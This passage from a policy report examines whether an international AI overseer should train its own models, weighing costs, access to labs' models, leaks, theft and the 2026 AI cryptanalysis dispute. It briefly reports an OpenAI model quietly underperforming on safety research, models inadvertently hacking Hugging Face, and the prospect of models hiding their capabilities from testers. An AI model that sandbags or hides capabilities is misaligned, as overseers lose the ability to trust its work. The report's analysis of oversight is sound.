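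At the end of November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. They told him that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. The institute formed this judgment and got a head of government to act on it without ever having trained a frontier model. The directors' own uncertainty suggests that access to models before release is not enough to establish whether the judgment is right.

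### What it costs to hire people

Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a recruitment notice for a British institute, lists pay of £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top level, the base salary is £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" adds £76,230. This allowance, more than half of top-level pay, lets the institute pay specialists above the usual civil service rates without raising the whole scale.

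UN salaries are less of an obstacle than they may seem, because an overseer using UN scales could pay at least as well as the institute does. A senior specialist (grade P-5) starts at roughly $100,000 a year after tax, and a cost-of-living supplement brings this to perhaps $150,000 to $180,000 in Vienna, Geneva or New York. The institute's top salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000, or $115,000, after British taxes.

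Frontier labs pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer salaries of about $300,000 to $500,000, excluding stock. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

The labs' total spending is larger still. According to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of this money pays for serving customers, which an overseer would not have to do.

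| Organization | Money | Pay for technical specialists |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million a year (about $86 million) | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $85,000 to $190,000) |
| US center | $15 million operating budget | Federal scales, which end just below $200,000 |
| UN organizations | Varies by organization | About $150,000 to $180,000 after tax for a senior specialist, with the supplement |
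| Anthropic | About $17.6 billion in operating costs in three months | About $300,000 to $500,000 in salary, plus shares |

At that rate, Anthropic would take about eleven hours to spend an amount equal to the British institute's annual budget, and less than two weeks to spend what CERN's member states contribute in a year.

Governments could nevertheless afford to match the labs' pay for a small staff. Two hundred specialists at $2 million each would cost $400 million a year, or about two days of Anthropic's operating costs. But paying an inspector several times as much as the UN secretary-general would be politically difficult. Governments could get around this by contracting an outside organization to run the laboratory. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes this arrangement for the United States, because no existing federal institution has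 enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. The American government already funds contractor-run laboratories, such as Los Alamos, whose staff are not on federal pay scales.

An overseer may not need to match the labs' pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. This is the best evidence so far for the 1946 consultants' claim that good scientists will join an overseer if it offers them interesting work. The institute's staff study how to control badly behaved models and how AI persuades people, and they see some models before the public does. But they don't join to train frontier models, so the institute's success is better evidence for letting an overseer research testing and safety than for letting it develop frontier models.

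The EU AI Office also offers a public purpose, and it has more legal power, but it has had more trouble filling senior posts. The consultants would have expected this contrast because the office is mainly a regulator, although slow hiring procedures could also explain it.

### What it costs to train a model

Staff cost a frontier laboratory less than compute does. The illustrative training run from the discussion of inspections used 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $86 million, the British institute's entire annual budget.

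The institute could try to use public computers instead. The largest machine in the British program, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of roughly the kind assumed in the example. If the institute had the whole machine to itself, the run's 43.2 million chip-hours would take about 7,930 hours, or 330 days. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier, because the example used 6 × 10²⁵ operations and Epoch AI estimated that xAI had already used about eight times as many to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

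An overseer that had money for one large training run but few experiments would also learn less than it might hope, because it would mostly be copying methods that others had already found. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training of released models.

Testing a model costs much less than training it. If inspectors gave a model 1,000 attempts at difficult hacking tasks, with $1,000 of computing for each, the total would be $1 million, about 1 percent of the cost of the training run. The British institute can afford tests of that size several times a year, but it could not afford to repeat the training of even one of the models it tests.

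### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the British institute lost access that it had come to depend on. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until US agencies had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the request was made "because they're American companies." Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model for testing (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

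The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls by about 5 percent in 17 days, so the institute missed little scientific progress. The greater risk was that a company could have released a model in that time, because testers who find a dangerous ability after release cannot prevent it from spreading.

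The request was part of a wider change. In July CNBC reported that the US administration had begun to decide which companies and organizations could use the newest models, which the labs had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of that report, also includes the White House's reply that it does not approve private companies' releases. Whatever the exact arrangement, a British agreement with an American lab is of little use if the American government objects.

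An international overseer would be in the same position unless the United States had agreed by treaty to give it access. European law is only a partial substitute for such a treaty. The EU can fine an American company for refusing access, but the company could keep the model out of Europe, and the US government might tell it to do so.

An overseer that trained its own models would still depend on national governments. It would need advanced chips, nearly all of which are designed by American companies and subject to American export controls. It would also need a data center, and the host country's government could shut off the power. A government willing to break its promise to give the overseer access to the labs could also interfere with the overseer's own laboratory. The overseer would at least keep the models it had already trained, which would help as long as they stayed close to the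 frontier.

### Models the public has not seen

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. An overseer that can test only public models is therefore always behind the labs. The gap can be large. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

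Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the progress it made on about 9 percent of them took little human help. The results included proofs of conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. Even the most skilled tester could not have learned this from OpenAI's public models the day before.

Mathematicians could check the model's work without using the model. About 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Experts can read the rest. The OPCW's examiners have the same advantage over the laboratories they test.

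But a company chooses which results to publish. A reader of the manuscripts can confirm that the model is very good at mathematics, but cannot tell whether it is equally good at designing a pathogen or breaking into a power station. The reader also cannot learn how long OpenAI had been using the model or what it cost to train. An overseer would need to examine the model and the company's records to answer these questions.

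Even the EU's new powers may not cover models that labs use only internally. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a lab that used a powerful model only for its own research, especially outside Europe, could argue that the law did not apply to it. The British and American agreements concentrate on testing before release, so they too may leave out models that a lab does not plan to release.

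### Could guaranteed access replace the overseer's own models?

The case for giving an overseer access to labs' models and records, instead of having it do its own training runs, is strong if the access is deep enough. Inspectors need more than the finished model and its weights. They also need a version without safeguards, to find out what the model can do, and records of the experiments behind it, to judge whether a compute threshold is out of date. The agreements with the US center already allow for versions with fewer safeguards, but no institute has a comparable routine right to read a lab's experiment records.

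If inspectors can test a model only when a lab is about to release it, the lab can use its best model internally without showing it to them. To cover internal models, the rules could instead require access when a training run reaches a certain size or loss, or at fixed intervals such as every month.

The best argument for an overseer doing its own training runs is that some questions need an experiment. Suppose inspectors suspect that a new training method makes models better at hiding what they can do. They would want to train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and compare them. That would settle the question more clearly than any amount of testing on the finished model.

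Inspectors could require the lab to run that experiment on its own computers. They would specify the design in advance, and could check the result with the same repeat tests they use for a declared run. The result would apply to the lab's actual method and scale. If the overseer trained its own pair of models, it would probably have to use less compute and guess at details the lab had kept secret.

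Labs would object to the cost, and some would worry that inspectors would use such requests to slow them down. It would help to limit the requests, for example to 1 percent of a lab's research compute. At a large lab, that share would still give inspectors more computing power than most public institutes can offer, and it would grow whenever the lab bought more chips. A laboratory with a fixed government budget would fall further behind the labs each year.

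This arrangement still leaves the overseer with staff who have never trained a frontier model. It could hire some people who have, or train models well below the frontier, which the British program's computers would allow. Training such models would teach its staff how training works and what can go wrong, but would not show them problems that appear only at the largest scale.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

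Inspectors also depend on what a lab's employees are willing and allowed to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

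The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

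Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers told METR and which rules applied. Companies have good reason to control who shares information about their models, and an honest evaluator would accept some limits. But METR works with OpenAI by agreement, so OpenAI also sets the rules for what its employees may discuss. An employee who is unsure about those rules will probably say less, even if the company doesn't intend this.

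An overseer could avoid much of this uncertainty with a charter that lists the subjects lab employees may discuss with inspectors, protects the employees from dismissal for doing so, and punishes inspectors who leak what they hear. The charter might also allow private interviews, since few people will criticize a manager who is present. Interviews and whistleblowing would both be poor ways to verify an agreement if employees thought they could be fired for talking.

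An overseer's own research would be a weak substitute for these conversations. Its staff might discover that a certain kind of model can deceive its testers, but they would not learn that a particular lab had noticed this and decided to continue.

### AI agents as research staff

A staff of a few hundred could do more if AI agents did part of the work. Epoch AI, whose employees estimate training compute and study data centers, tested agents on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so an overseer would have to test agents on its own tasks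 before choosing one.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, so agents could already help look for undeclared sites. The models did worse on research tasks, where they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An overseer needs its best people for that kind of judgment, such as recognizing that a small experiment could make a compute threshold obsolete. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in anything used to grade reports.

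Google DeepMind has much more experience with agents than any government institute. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but it had seen no significant speedup in its overall AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. By late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

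The two statements may describe different periods or different kinds of help. If the October account is more accurate, agents are unlikely to replace many of an overseer's experts soon. Agents will become more useful to the overseer if the November account is more accurate, but they will also speed up the labs. The labs have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power to run them on, so agents alone would not enable an overseer to overtake a lab in research.

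Agents could still help an overseer keep track of what labs are doing. Suppose a lab records 10,000 experiments a week, and 50 inspectors can each read 20 records a day. They would read half of the records in a five-day week. If agents sorted the records first and passed on the most important tenth, the same inspectors could read those in one day. They could spend the rest of the week following up what they found and reading a random sample of the discarded records, to estimate how much the agents had missed.

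The best agents will usually come from the companies under inspection. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, a particular problem for an overseer that depends on labs' models. Inspectors could check for this by planting records with known problems among the real ones, much as the OPCW sends control samples to its laboratories, and by having a second company's model read the same files. They could also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no lab could withdraw or alter them. The British institute's results suggest that these models would be four to seven months behind the best closed models on the market at hacking, and further behind those the labs had not yet released.

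## Whether the overseer's own research would add to the danger

An overseer with its own laboratory might create some of the dangers it exists to prevent. It could discover a harmful capability before anyone else. Departing staff or member governments could spread what it learned, and thieves could copy its models. Its safety research could make AI more capable, and rival governments could treat its program as a reason to speed up their own. If the laboratory trailed several companies, it would add little to the dangers they already create, but it would add much more if it led the field, as the 1946 consultants wanted.

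### Finding the danger first

Researchers sometimes discover new forms of attack just by testing what a model can do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two that the company's researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher does. Neither attack affected a system in use.

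An overseer could have found the same attacks by testing the same model, whether it had trained the model or borrowed it. So both testing and frontier training carry this risk, and an overseer could avoid it only by not looking closely at what models can do.

Models can also do damage that nobody intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. An overseer with fewer engineers might react even more slowly.

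### Results that leave with the staff

A serious nuclear leak came from an international project that was entirely civilian. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations, through a company called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who never held a senior post there, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and translated German documents about one of the designs. He went home in 1975 with drawings and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to build its enrichment plant. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

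Staff can also misuse what they work with. In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army biodefense laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his spores and his skill from a program meant to protect people from anthrax.

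Limits on length of service like those at the IAEA and the OPCW would make leaks more likely at a research laboratory. With 200 researchers and a seven-year limit, about 29 would leave every year, and after ten years nearly 300 former employees would know at least some of the laboratory's methods. Most would go back to member countries or to companies. Leaks would matter for anything that only the overseer had discovered, but hardly at all for methods that thousands of employees at frontier labs already know, as long as those labs are operating.

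### Stolen models

Pakistan needed years of engineering to make use of centrifuge drawings, but a stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without a government's help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. An international overseer would have to get that help from its host country, and other members would wonder whether the host's security services were copying the models for themselves.

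The added risk of theft depends on how many other laboratories hold frontier models. Suppose each such laboratory has a 5 percent chance per year of losing a model to thieves. With five laboratories, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Adding the overseer's as a sixth raises it to about 26 percent. But if an agreement had stopped all the others, the overseer's laboratory would be the only place to steal a new model from, and it would raise the yearly risk from zero to 5 percent, or about 40 percent over ten years.

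### Safety work that makes models more capable

Safety researchers have already sped up AI development at least once. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which of two results was better. They wanted systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred a model trained this way to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained with the same technique, came out that November and set off the commercial race.

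OpenAI might have found another way to make its models useful, so we can't tell from this case how much time the method saved. But the case does show that the same improvement can make a model both better behaved and easier to sell. An overseer that learned to read a model's internal workings would face the same difficulty, because developers could use that knowledge to find and fix whatever limited the model's performance. If the overseer kept its method secret, developers could not use it to make their models safer.

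### Biodefense research that looked like weapons work

Fear of someone else's research can start a race even when the fear is mistaken. The United States began its wartime bomb project largely because scientists thought Germany might get there first. By the end of 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that the Germans were far from building a bomb, but the American project continued.

A more recent case involved work that its sponsors considered defensive. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been secretly studying how an enemy might make and use biological weapons. It described three projects:

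- **Clear Vision:** the CIA had a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs built and tested, because it feared that such devices were for sale.
- **Bacchus:** a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment from ordinary suppliers and made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing.
- **Jefferson:** the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

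The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets countries keep germs for protective purposes. Its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception, so the bomblet was the hardest project to defend. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether it was legal. Critics argued that the United States would have treated the same work in a hostile country as proof of a weapons program.

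In July 2001 the Bush administration had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, and officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. Research meant to guard against cheating had therefore helped to defeat a system for detecting it, and the convention still has no inspectors.

There is little evidence that any country started a weapons program because of these disclosures. Mistaken suspicion played some part earlier. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote that he had believed in a hidden American program until he toured American sites in December 1991. That belief also suited people who wanted to keep their own program going.

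The projects differed in how much they could help an inspector. Bacchus tested whether a hidden germ factory produces signs that outsiders can detect, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Jefferson would have settled a question about a vaccine, which nobody could do without the strain. Clear Vision mostly showed how well a weapon worked. An international laboratory could have eased some suspicions by inviting Russian scientists to watch, but then more people would have learned how to build the bomblet.

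### An agreement to stop frontier research

One way to avoid all these harms is for nobody, including the overseer, to do frontier research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that studies risks from advanced AI, wants an international agreement of this kind because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's governance team set out a full draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. A technical body under the council would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

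The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI.

#### Why a limit on chips is not enough

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think the limits on training would fail without it. Sixteen chips running at half their peak speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be worth hiding. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same capability would take 1/27 of the computing after three years, and the 16 chips could reach it in under two months. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary consumer computers, which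 Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A treaty could account for steady improvement by lowering its limits on a schedule, but not for an unexpected jump. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that counting chips would be useless.

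#### Deciding which research to allow

Under the draft, the coalition would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The ban would cover a better training algorithm, because it makes general models more capable, and a method for splitting a training run among many small sites, because it would help people evade inspectors. Research on self-driving cars and other narrow applications would stay legal. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the draft has two classes of restricted research: controlled research, which people could do under monitoring, and banned research, which would be illegal.

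Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, for instance from a published list. This addresses the 1946 consultants' worry that inspectors cannot look for a method they have never heard of. Inspectors would only have to notice that a method was not on the list. Like the consultants' "red light", an unlisted method would be evidence of forbidden research.

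Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check on researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The 2026 paper on verification catalogs 28 mechanisms but leaves open where the boundary of banned research should lie.

That boundary will be hard to draw, because safety research can also make models more capable. Whoever draws it at the technical body would need to understand frontier methods. Under a halt, though, getting that expertise would be much less of a problem than it would be today. The coalition could hire people who had worked at the labs, and their knowledge would stay useful for years because nobody could legally develop newer methods. The overseer wouldn't need its own frontier laboratory to have this expertise, and it could spend its research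 budget on sensors and defenses.

#### Where a halt leaves the overseer ignorant

This case is strong if the halt holds. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt, and that countries outside the agreement or secret projects by member states could make it fail. They expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An overseer that had done no frontier research for ten years would struggle to tell them how close the secret project was to success.

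The conditions for ending the halt also require research. One possible condition is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has become a field with a years-long record of success. Researchers could do much of this work on existing models. Another possible condition is an AI development project under worldwide monitoring, so the draft postpones an international frontier project without ruling one out.

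Supporters of a single international laboratory, such as the proposed MAGIC, would start it immediately and give it exclusive rights to frontier AI research. This would reduce the danger of a race, because no company could lawfully compete with the laboratory. It would also make containing the laboratory's work more important, because the laboratory would be the most valuable target for thieves and its managers would control the most powerful technology in the world.

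### Rules for containing a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes in more detail than most how such a project could control itself. Her report assumes that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, and takes no position on whether it should. She recommends these rules, among others:

- **Regular reports:** technical teams would test their models and report the results every quarter, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list.
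- **Early warnings:** a capability would have to be reported well before it was dangerous enough to require a pause.
- **Pauses:** both technical staff and leaders could stop work in an emergency, and each new stage would need a positive case that it was safe.
- **An independent board:** technical experts with legal authority could refuse permission to train a new model or give a system more access.
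- **Dissent:** staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept them anonymous, and somebody would have to resolve the matter.
- **Automated research:** the board would set limits on what AI systems could do in research, with closer oversight as they speeded it up.

Effective compute counts improvements in methods as well as the number of operations, so a team could not avoid a test by training more efficiently. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required new tests after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 100-fold, a project would test its models six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

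Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC for emergencies, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An overseer could build something similar fairly easily, but deciding who should receive the messages would be harder. If every member government received an alert, a hostile one would also learn that the dangerous capability was possible.

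Many of the other rules also assume a national government. Congress could give the board its powers and protect whistleblowers, but an international laboratory's charter would have to do both. Member states would want seats on the board, and a board of diplomats would be slower to judge a technical risk than the experts she has in mind. The states might still agree to let any one of several experts from different countries stop an experiment, since a mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken approval.

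Companies already limit who can use some dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that field, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An overseer could also restrict a dangerous result to the few people who need it. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also require the kind of secrecy that made the biodefense projects look so suspicious.

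A narrower research program needs fewer of these rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team develop ways to verify future agreements, including controls built into chips, and try to work with other countries on them. Few governments would mind the theft of a better device for measuring a chip's workload, although a cheater could study it for weaknesses.

### The cryptography dispute of late 2026

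In November and December 2026, companies, cryptographers and the US government argued over whether to slow research into breaking codes with AI. The dispute involved two sets of results, one public and one secret.

#### What Anthropic published

On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard that NIST, the US standards agency, chose them as the basis for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of its standards for withstanding future quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of an outside panel. The panel's verdict appeared on the same day as the results, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

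The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size *n*, an exponential method might take 2ⁿ steps and a quasi-polynomial one *n* to the power log₂ *n*. Going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 512 multiplies the work of the first by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits, and the work of the second by only about 131,000. Making the problem larger therefore protects structured-lattice systems less than their designers thought.

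At the sizes in use now, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which already need far more than anyone can perform. The panel expected researchers to improve the new attack. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, and thought Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The same research had found both a possible weakness and evidence about what might replace the weakened systems.

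#### What the companies kept secret

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies had reported them to the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other US offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

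The administration had also asked the labs to pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had told the NSA that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Google in November and Anthropic, by one account, since October. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The two companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and would not publish their methods.

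The NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. The same could happen to most of the staff of an international overseer based in the United States.

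#### Goldwasser's case for continuing

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued against slowing the work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls for care in disclosing discoveries, but not for fewer discoveries. She argues that people trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers have long held the same view of testing.

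The facts mostly support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others with similar models will find some too. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the company gave up about two-thirds of that lead in this field. The warning was useful. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later, and Google and Mozilla are also moving faster.

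The officials' fear of theft is still reasonable, because an unpublished attack is dangerous until people have replaced the code it breaks. That is a reason to protect the results and perhaps to stop short of building a working attack. A pause in the research would protect people only if nobody else was likely to make the same discovery in the meantime.

Cryptography is also an unusually favorable case, because the replacement codes already existed. If an overseer discovered how to make a more contagious virus, there might be no vaccine, and early knowledge would help an attacker more than a doctor.

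An overseer would also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw it finds. The American labs reported to one government, but an international body would answer to many, and some of their spy agencies would want to use the flaw before anyone repaired it. The body's charter could require it to first tell the people who can repair the flaw, then tell all members on a fixed date. Security researchers who find flaws in software often give the maker 90 days, though replacing a widely used code takes much longer.

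### Which research adds more to detection than to danger

These cases suggest judging an overseer's research by subject, according to how much it would help inspectors and how much harm it could do.

| Research | What it adds to detection | What it adds to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, chip registries and ways to catch faked records | A great deal | Little, although published weaknesses could help cheaters |
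| Measuring how fast methods improve from labs' own records | A great deal | Little if the records stay confidential |
| Testing existing models for dangerous abilities | A great deal | Moderate, since testers may discover new attacks |
| Studying how existing models work inside | Some, especially for spotting deception | Moderate, since the findings may also improve models |
| Small experiments with new training methods | Much, when limits need revising | Considerable, since a success makes existing limits too lax |
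| Training frontier models | Little beyond what access to labs' models provides | High if the overseer leads the field, lower if it trails |
| Building working weapons or attacks | Little once there is good reason to think they would work | Very high |

Bacchus would belong near the top of the table, with the work on sensors, and Clear Vision at the bottom. The code-breaking research belongs with testing, as long as the researchers stop once they have shown that a weakness is real. An agency overseeing atomic explosives could similarly have tightened its rules for the hydrogen bomb without exploding one.

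Small experiments with new training methods are the hardest to judge. While frontier labs are running thousands of them, an overseer can learn more from the labs' records than from adding a few of its own. If an agreement stopped the labs from running them, there would be no new records to read, and the overseer would have a better reason to run some itself. But each success would then be an advance that somebody could steal, so the overseer would have to keep the experiments small and few, and stop when it knew enough to lower the limit.
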